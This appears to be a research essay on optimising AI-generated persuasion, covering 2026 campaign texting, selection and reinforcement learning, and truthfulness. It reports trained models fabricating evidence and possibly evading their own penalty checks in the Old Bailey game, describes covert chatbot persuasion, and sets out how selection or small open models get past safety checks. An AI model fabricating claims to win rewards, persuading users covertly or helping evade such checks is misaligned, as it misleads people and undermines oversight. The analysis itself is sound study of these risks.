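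Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, use clicks as a substitute for sales, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Clicks are an even weaker substitute for changes of opinion. An appeal for a smoking ban might get many clicks from people who already support one or are curious about a vague headline, without persuading anybody. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made advertisements to AI-generated ones, but people can dislike an advertisement and still be influenced by it.

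### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Campaigns used language models widely in the 2026 US midterm elections, but there is much more public evidence of this use than of its persuasive effect. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), 39 people running for Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The payments appear in official spending disclosures, which are better evidence than a company's client list. But the candidates could just as well have used their subscriptions to draft schedules as to write appeals to voters.

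Some campaigns also had AI systems exchange text messages with voters. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a Republican strategist says that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one in his run for Congress as a Democrat in West Virginia.

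Most figures on these systems come from the companies that sell them. A partner at Vector Political told NPR in July that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held more than 20,000 conversations. The chief executive of Convos said it had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 so far in 2026. These figures don't measure persuasion. NPR also found that clients were reluctant to discuss their use of the technology publicly. Competitors in traditional political texting objected that the systems might give voters false information or say something terrible in a politician's name.

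The average effect is probably small, because few people reply. Vector Political reports that 5% to 10% of people answer a text and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more messages, which is 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. Even if these long exchanges changed opinions as much as the average conversation in the UK experiments, about 9 points, the effect per person contacted would be 0.05 to 0.2 points. People who chat at length with a campaign may also be supporters already.

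The cost of persuading voters in conversations with chatbots may still be competitive. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter from two survey experiments, compared with $100 for equally persuasive traditional methods. The same study found that traditional methods currently work better at large scale. One reason could be that it is hard to get people to reply.

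It is also unclear how much a campaign gains from conversation or personal tailoring. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes controlled experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which conversations with chatbots influenced voters' attitudes and intentions. But in a study covered in Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026), neither highly customised messages nor long conversations worked better than one basic argument. The UK researchers, by contrast, found conversations considerably more persuasive than single messages, at least at first. If the study Petrova covers better reflects real campaigns, campaigns would do better to spend their money on testing one good message.

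Swayable sells message testing. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, an article on its website, Packer claims that the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues report that Swayable tested advertisements for Democrats in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022.

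Packer also argues that campaigns can persuade people on any issue, because the top 10% of advertisements tested well whatever their subject. Those results are partly due to the winner's curse. Suppose every advertisement had the same true effect of 1 point. If 500 people watched each one and their answers had a standard deviation of 35 points, the top 10% would still appear to have an average effect of about 3.7 points.

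After the elections, Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that AI-generated advertisements had made no difference to voters. The ads may well have had little effect, but election results are too crude to rule out an effect of a percentage point or less. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly leaving some voters out of its advertising or texting and surveying both groups later.

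Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, expects the data that AI companies collected during these elections to help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. Records of what voters asked and which messages they answered would help a campaign choose topics. But to train a model to score persuasiveness, the companies would also need to know whose opinions changed, which text message logs rarely show.

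## What optimising for persuasion does to truthfulness

A scorer that measures only persuasive effect ignores accuracy. If false messages tend to score higher than true ones, the selected message is more likely to contain a falsehood than a candidate picked at random, even though nobody asked the model to lie.

### How selection can favour falsehood

Suppose one in ten of the charity's candidate appeals contains an invented statistic, and these appeals score one standard deviation higher on average than the accurate ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the highest-scoring of 20 appeals will contain an invented statistic about 36% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 70% of the time.

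Selection can also favour truthful appeals. If readers distrust the invented statistics, so that appeals containing them score one standard deviation lower, the highest-scoring of 20 appeals contains an invented statistic only about 1% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to any measure of inaccuracy, such as the number of false claims in a message. Let τ be its standard deviation among the candidates and c its correlation with their scores. If inaccuracy rises in a straight line with the score, the winner's expected inaccuracy exceeds the average candidate's by

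c · τ · m(n)

where m(n) is the same factor that determines the gain in persuasion. What matters here is the correlation with the scores, not with the true effects. If an AI judge is too impressed by statistics, it will pick messages with more invented ones even if real readers ignore them.

### Accuracy in the UK chatbot experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* directly tests how selecting replies for persuasiveness affects accuracy, because the researchers checked the facts in conversations with and without selection. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. All those messages came from one version of GPT-4o,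 so the agreement may be lower for messages from other models.

For the two Llama models, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points while raising the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. A very weak negative correlation between accuracy and score could explain this drop. If the share of accurate claims has a standard deviation of 30 points across replies, a correlation of −0.05 is enough.

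Other ways of making the models more persuasive reduce accuracy more. When the prompt called for facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also 12.53 percentage points lower than that of the August 2024 version, which was much less persuasive.

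The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one overall.

These figures do not show that the false claims made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt (the estimated difference was −0.73 points, which could easily be chance). Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors may be a side effect of making many claims, because a model that has to produce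 22 facts in nine minutes will run short of well-established ones.

The fabrication test was weak, though. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, which in a conversation with ten claims is one extra falsehood for every four participants. A change that small could hardly have had a visible effect on opinions. The statistical comparison across conditions is better evidence, but the researchers did not assign the number of false claims at random.

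Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, with no clear change in persuasion. So training on persuasive material does not always make a model less accurate, though accuracy did fall with the methods that optimised most strongly for persuasion.

It matters to the charity whether false claims make messages more persuasive or are only a by-product of optimising for persuasion. If they are a by-product, the charity can replace them with true claims and lose almost no persuasiveness.

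### Training a model to win

Best-of-n selection has to repeat its search for every message. Reinforcement learning, the method Meta used for its advertising model, instead changes the model. Each round of training makes messages like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. After many rounds, the model's first answer can score as high as the best of many messages from the original model.

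Training can also make rare messages common. If training rewards inventing documents, a model that did so in one message out of a thousand can end up doing it in nearly all of them.

El and Zou (2025) tried a simple form of this in *Moloch's Bargain*. A model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the version that most readers preferred. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay truthful and gave them a source text to work from, and GPT-4o checked the messages against that text.

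The table gives results for a variant in which the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, and the second column shows how far that rate is above 50%.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
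| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases. El and Zou emphasise the relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts, but the absolute rates are low. They tested each model on 1,024 items per task, and a rough calculation based on that number suggests that only Qwen's rise on social media is clearly larger than chance would produce. It also suggests that the evidence for Llama's fall on the same task is stronger than the evidence for any of the other four rises.

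Some of the errors were minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another gave a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78.

El and Zou also found that the training made Llama's sales pitches more appealing to people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 paired comparisons. In this case the pitches became only slightly less honest, with about three more in every thousand being misleading.

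### The Old Bailey game

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they used full reinforcement learning in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A language model plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant is guilty. After each round, the juror states the probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward is the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

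The prosecutor works from a fixed list of evidence, so fabrication is fairly easy to identify. Any witness, document or object it mentions that is not on the list or in the background to the case is made up.

The researchers trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors before a sceptical juror that began with a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised this probability by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps it raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. The 8-billion-parameter model's increase grew from 37 to 86 points. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest. In a pre-First World War case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained model invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub.

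Training against a more open-minded juror, which began at 50%, led to fabrication in 73% of games, compared with nearly all games for the sceptical juror. Fabrication also carried over to persuading a buyer to view a house and giving advice on nutrition, neither of which was part of the training.

Wei and colleagues classified the strategies used in 8,800 games and compared them with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Fabricating evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Logical argument, an honest method, was also among them, and the reward did not distinguish it from the others.

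The models did not always know that their claims were false. When the researchers asked whether fabricated claims were true, models with more training said yes more often. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, so subtler fabrications do not explain the increase. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor than outside the game. So training can make a model less accurate without teaching it to deceive on purpose, and a developer who looks only for deliberate lies would miss part of the problem.

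All these gains are changes in the stated belief of a language model, not of a person. The researchers also told the juror in its prompt that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. This makes inventing documents unusually rewarding, because the juror cannot doubt them, whereas a human juror might ask to see the note. The researchers found similar trade-offs with a second model as juror, but different models may share the same weaknesses.

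*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) provides some evidence that language models misjudge what persuades people. Their judgements about whether an argument would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with whether it had changed real people's minds. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. An invented document looks like a sign of credibility, so a model trained to persuade AI jurors may learn to fabricate more than would help it persuade humans.

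Training has also had weaker effects on people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found no clear gain from preference optimisation in its experiment.

### Rewarding honesty as well as persuasion

Wei and colleagues then tried to keep the prosecutor honest. They first listed 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies in the prompt, which reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Training the models beforehand on honest games played by GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger OpenAI model, reduced it more, by 45.1% and 16.4%. But most of the improvement disappeared once the models trained for belief change. In some games, the model's argument included strategies that its written reasoning had correctly labelled as forbidden.

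The best results came from changing the reward. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for every forbidden strategy used in a game, a heavy penalty given that the largest possible gain in belief is 0.9. Together with the list and the honest examples, this cut forbidden strategies by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger one. The models still became more persuasive, by 31.0% and 48.5% respectively, but these gains were less than half the roughly 76% and 132% they had made without safeguards.

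The penalty worked better against coercion, such as telling the juror what to conclude, than against distortion and fabrication. After being trained to recognise fabricated claims, the models could spot them almost perfectly but still used them about as often as before.

The same model imposed the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to evade its checks. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in 30 games, including some played by models trained with the penalty, which is reassuring, but 30 games are too few to rule out the problem.

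### Whether truth has an advantage with people

The Old Bailey game does not show how well falsehoods persuade humans. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

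In three of the experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, the prompt instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, and the share of false claims the models made when arguing for a theory.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
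| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

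Models that made false claims more often were not necessarily more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini and Grok, yet it had the largest effect when arguing for a theory. The models differ in many other ways, but this result fits the UK finding that the number of false claims did not in itself affect persuasion.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it roughly as effective at debunking them. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model's effect was 64% of what it was without the instruction. These figures imply that somewhat more than half of the overall loss in effectiveness came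 from weaker arguments and the rest from the model's failure to promote the theory.

That seems to conflict with the UK result, in which false claims did not increase persuasion. A likely explanation is that the policies in the UK experiments had respectable evidence on both sides, so the model could persuade people without making things up. Somebody arguing that the moon landing was a hoax has far fewer true facts to work with. If so, having to be truthful barely limits a charity with good evidence about smoking but severely limits someone promoting a fiction.

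The results of the experiment with the accuracy instruction are less certain than those of the others. Costello and colleagues preregistered the other three experiments but not this one, and they compared its results with those of participants recruited separately. The fall from 11.9 to 4.6 points is too large to be chance, but differences between the groups could have contributed to it.

The averages also leave out one advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for it.

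Arguing against a theory had a larger advantage over promoting it when participants in the last experiment wrote mock social media posts about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share them. After conversations against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Conversations promoting a theory had much smaller effects. Claude and Grok raised willingness to publish a supporting post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, and both increases could be due to chance.

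People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe. A scorer trained on willingness to share could therefore favour false messages less than one trained on changes of opinion. But the evidence is about people's intentions to share imaginary posts, and a scorer trained on clicks might behave differently from both.

Corrections worked well too. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the model might have misled them, then chatted with a second model that rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. Outside an experiment, few people would get a correction this prompt and complete.

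### Checking the candidates

Costello and colleagues used each model's first answers, so their results do not show whether an instruction to be accurate would still work if the most persuasive of many answers were selected. If a model writes 20 appeals under such an instruction, a few may still break it, and selecting only for persuasiveness will favour those if they persuade better. The same problem appeared in the Old Bailey game, where the safeguards weakened as the model was trained.

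The charity can instead check every candidate and discard those with false claims before choosing a winner. An honest sender loses very little persuasive effect this way. Suppose half of its 20 appeals fail the check, and accuracy is unrelated to persuasiveness. In the earlier example with an average effect of 1 point, a spread of 0.5 and a scorer with ρ = 0.7, the winner's expected effect falls from 1.65 points to 1.54. Generating another 20 appeals would make up the difference and cost almost nothing.

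The fact-check has to be good, because the false appeals it misses are more likely to be selected than accurate ones. In the earlier example, one appeal in ten contains an invented statistic and scores one standard deviation higher. A fact-checker that catches 90% of these, and never rejects an accurate appeal, leaves invented statistics in about 1% of the remaining candidates. The best of 20 remaining candidates still contains one about 5% of the time, compared with 36% without the fact-checker. For the best of 1,000, the rate is about 16%, compared with 70%. Even with this improvement, the charity should also have a person check the selected appeal.

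### Misleading people with true facts

An appeal can pass every fact-check and still mislead. Suppose ten towns ban smoking in public places, with no effect on heart attacks. Hospital admissions for heart attacks still change from one year to the next, with a standard deviation of 10%. In the town with the largest fall, admissions will drop by about 15% on average. A charity campaigning for such bans can truthfully report that figure and leave out the other nine towns, and its readers will conclude that bans prevent heart attacks.

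Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. There was a good deal of it in the conversations studied by Costello and colleagues. Even in the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations promoting conspiracies, belief rose by 10.7 points with safeguards removed, 11.5 points with the standard model and 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction. The instruction mostly affected the accuracy of individual claims, which is separate from the accuracy of the overall conclusion.

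A sender can gain from choosing what to reveal even if the audience understands what is going on. Suppose people will support a smoking ban if they think it at least 50% likely to save lives, and at the moment they put the chance at 30%. The charity commissions a study and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. A study that always found the truth would win their support 30% of the time. But the charity chooses a design that always gives a favourable result if bans work and also gives one three times in seven if they don't. The chance of a favourable result is then

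0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

After a favourable result, a reader who knows the design should put the probability that bans work at 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and support the ban. The charity has doubled its chance of success without publishing anything false.

Bayesian persuasion is economists' term for persuading someone by choosing what information to disclose. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to design games in which one model tries to change another's stance on a disputed claim. With reinforcement learning, a model with only 3 billion parameters became about as good at this as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other receiving models. Cheng and You present this as strategic disclosure that needs no deception. But the reward depended only on the receiver's final stance, so it didn't discourage false claims. Models made things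 up in the Old Bailey game, which used a similar reward.

Most readers of a charity's email don't know how the charity chose its facts, so a selection of true facts probably misleads them more than it would mislead the ideal reader in the theory. If the charity removes false claims and then generates more messages to choose from, the highest-scoring messages will tend to be those with the true facts that leave the strongest impression, and these facts may well be the least representative.

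A better test would measure what readers believe afterwards. The charity could ask them how much heart attack admissions fell across all ten towns, and reject any appeal that makes their answers less accurate than the control group's. This would catch the selective figure, which a fact-checker has to pass because it is accurate. But the test needs real readers and a question with a known answer, so it can't be used for much of what people disagree about in politics.

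## How selection changes the risk of misuse, and what limits it

Anyone who wants to mislead voters or smokers can already ask a language model for one article and publish it. Selection adds to this danger only if choosing among many versions achieves something that a single answer would not. There are several reasons to think it does, but each has a serious objection. A broader doubt about all of them is whether effects measured on paid participants carry over to a public that can ignore the message.

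### What tests of average output miss

Most persuasion tests measure unselected outputs. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

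A ranking like this could change once a sender selects among messages. Suppose one model's messages have an average effect of 2.0 points with a spread of 0.2, and another's have an average of 1.8 with a spread of 0.8. The first model looks more persuasive in an ordinary test. But if a sender picks the best of 20 messages using a scorer with ρ = 0.7, the expected effect is 2.26 points for the first model and 2.85 for the second.

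Ordinary tests also tend to miss rare messages. If a model writes a certain kind of message once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who reads 100 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. A sender who generates 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of getting at least one such message.

Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that experiments may fail to bring out a model's full persuasive ability. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the Zurich researchers' accounts reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. However, those accounts also used several models and invented personal histories, and their success was measured by what users did rather than by contractors' ratings. The gap between the two percentiles is therefore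 weak evidence about the effect of selection.

The direct evidence suggests that tests of average output miss less than the theory implies. In the UK chatbot experiments, prompting company-trained models to use facts and evidence generally increased persuasion more than selection did. An evaluator who uses a good prompt would therefore capture most of what selection achieved with those models. These tests would miss more with lightly trained models, which gained more from selection.

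### Harmless candidates and a harmful choice

Suppose a tobacco company wants smokers to put off quitting. It asks a language model for 20 short, accurate articles about how hard quitting can be, a request a health service might also make. The company then surveys smokers and publishes the article that leaves them least inclined to quit. The company never includes its purpose in the request, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of the 20 articles.

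The articles could have no effect on average, because some discourage smokers while others prepare them for the difficulty. If the spread is 0.5 points and the survey has ρ = 0.7, the chosen article still lowers smokers' intention to quit by about 0.65 points. Selection can therefore pick a harmful message from a set that is harmless on average, and a safety check on individual answers would not catch it.

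Even without selection, though, the company could hide its purpose by asking for a single discouraging article and claiming that it was for a novel. Selection may also expose the company. If it hired a survey firm to test the articles, the firm would see all 20 next to a question about quitting, which reveals more about the company's aim than any one article does. The company could avoid this by scoring the articles with a model on its own computers, but if that scorer had ρ = 0.3, the expected harm would fall from 0.65 points to 0.28.

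Readers are unlikely to notice a problem that the checks missed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

### Getting around safeguards with a small model

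A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor conversations and ban accounts. These measures don't work against someone who downloads an open model. Small open models used to be less persuasive, but in the UK experiments, selection made one with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as GPT-4o.

But the scorer needed tens of thousands of recorded conversations, and anyone able to assemble those could probably also run a larger open model. Models also refuse less often than the argument assumes. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, models from four companies argued for political positions when asked. Among the models that Costello and colleagues told to promote conspiracy theories, only GPT-5.2 mostly refused. Someone who wants persuasive text on a controversial subject now has little reason to build a scorer for a small model, but that would change if more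 companies trained their models to refuse as GPT-5.2 did.

### Improving without knowing why

Someone who selects messages by their scores can find propaganda that works without knowing why it works, so they need less understanding of persuasion than someone who writes it themselves.

This could be an advantage, because experts' explanations are often wrong. Argyle (2025) suggests using language models in persuasion experiments much as psychologists use trained actors, since a model can vary an argument while keeping its tone and format consistent. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which a chatbot gave everyone the same facts and claims but in different styles. In one style, it asked reflective questions so that people might convince themselves. Participants moved about 2.5 to 4 points towards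 the opposing side, but the results contradicted predictions about the styles based on decades of research.

People also find it hard to turn feedback into skill, which a program that selects messages doesn't have to do. After elite debaters lost to AI in the comparison with human experts, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

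The experiment on persuasive styles also suggests that selection can add little. Neither customised messages nor long conversations did better than one basic argument, so a sender who tested them all would have gained almost nothing. Feedback helps only if the versions differ in their effects, although the sender doesn't need to know why they differ.

An operator also has to measure the right outcome. A covert operation on social media can count likes and replies, but it would struggle to survey its readers or set up a control group. If it keeps the posts with the most likes, it may only get better at pleasing people who already agree. An operator who doesn't know why a message worked also can't tell when it will stop working, which may be as soon as the next election.

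### Who gains the most

Selection helps senders with large audiences and budgets most, as the simulated Senate campaigns showed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Governments, companies and campaigns with the most resources could get the best systems. Or everyone could have equal access, and AI companies would gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The paper also describes how cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

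An AI company has a further advantage because people come to its chatbot already wanting something, so the chatbot does not have to get them interested in the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. When a chatbot promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, substantially more than when the books were only placed in front of them. Promotion still worked better than placement when the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the books as sponsored.

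The dependence on audiences mostly limits covert political operations. Parties and large companies have big audiences, but people know who they are and can hold them responsible. A network of fake accounts usually starts with no followers, so it has little to gain from a slightly better message. It can buy an audience. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that private sellers offer everything from inflated follower counts to entire influence campaigns at very low prices. But if the followers are fake too, the operation has nobody to persuade, and their likes make its tests useless.

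### AI swarms

In an article later published in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe how covert operations might combine many of these advantages. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

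A swarm could adapt by selecting the messages that work best. With enough data on how people react, they write, it could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning versions at machine speed and improve far faster than people could. Elsewhere they suggest that AI agents could run thousands of experiments an hour. They describe the resulting harms to democracy as conditional and say that the severity of those harms depends partly on platforms, markets and governments.

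However fast a swarm works, it still needs readers to test its messages. Suppose 1% of readers respond to one version of a post and 1.2% respond to another. The swarm would need about 43,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. A million such tests would take 85 billion views. The swarm could run smaller tests, but with 100 views per version it would choose the better one only about 55% of the time. Its average response rate would then be 1.11%, compared with 1.10% if it chose at random.

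The swarm could do better by pooling its test results. One test with 100 views is nearly useless, but a reward model trained on a million such tests might find patterns that apply to new posts, as the UK reward model did with individually noisy conversations. It would still predict responses rather than opinions, and fake or hostile replies could skew its predictions.

Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of how cost and speed limit human-run operations, though they add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. Testing arguments faster would not have solved its problem of reaching so few people, but testing which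 posts spread furthest might have helped more.

There is much less evidence of swarms than of simpler uses of AI. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for Africa, distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from human-led campaigns that use AI to write posts. In its most advanced category, agents change their own intermediate goals as well as their tactics. It finds that components such as memory and adaptive planning are already emerging, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms to be in wide use.

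The documented operations rely mostly on volume. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gives examples of influence operations that use AI to produce content quickly and in many languages, and of extremist groups that use it to expand recruitment. The institute notes that these examples do not show how effective the influence is. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies the same articles across hundreds of websites instead of selecting the most effective ones. Few people visit these sites, and the network's main audience appears to be the programs that collect training data for language models.

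*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives further cases. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations covered five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation had spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China.

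None of these accounts describes an operation that tested versions of a message against each other on real readers and used the results to write better ones. The closest documented case of covert selection is the Zurich experiment, in which a judge model chose the comments before anyone on the forum read them.

Testing would be hard to detect from outside. An investigator can collect an operation's posts but not the drafts it rejected, and an AI company has no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. The absence of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody is trying. The small audiences are stronger evidence, since an operation that had learned to write much better posts would probably reach more people.

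### Paid participants and ordinary users

The best evidence for AI's persuasive ability comes from people who had agreed to a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Among the human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers from a fundraising company. No individual human had an estimated persuasive effect higher than the AI average.

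AI also outperformed the canvassers when small amounts of real money were involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' company had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

AI replies in the first two of these experiments averaged 294 words, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a paid study, most people would leave the conversation sooner.

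Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well chatbots persuade people who don't have to listen. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

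The covert effect depends on how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If, for example, it came up with one user in ten and the chatbot was then as persuasive as in the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations. On that assumption, making the arguments 25% more persuasive would add only 0.009 standard deviations, so better arguments would help much less than more opportunities to make them.

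Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. The experiment supports this conclusion for one policy and one cautious form of covert persuasion. A chatbot that kept steering people towards the subject might persuade more of them, but users would be more likely to notice. Even a shift of 1 percentage point could matter if a company caused it among 100 million users, because about a million people would answer differently. An outside group could not easily do the same, because it would need control of a popular chatbot.

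*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments usually guarantee the first step and measure the second. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a psychologist who has run many of the experiments, similarly calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar.

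In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit both harmful and helpful uses for the foreseeable future.

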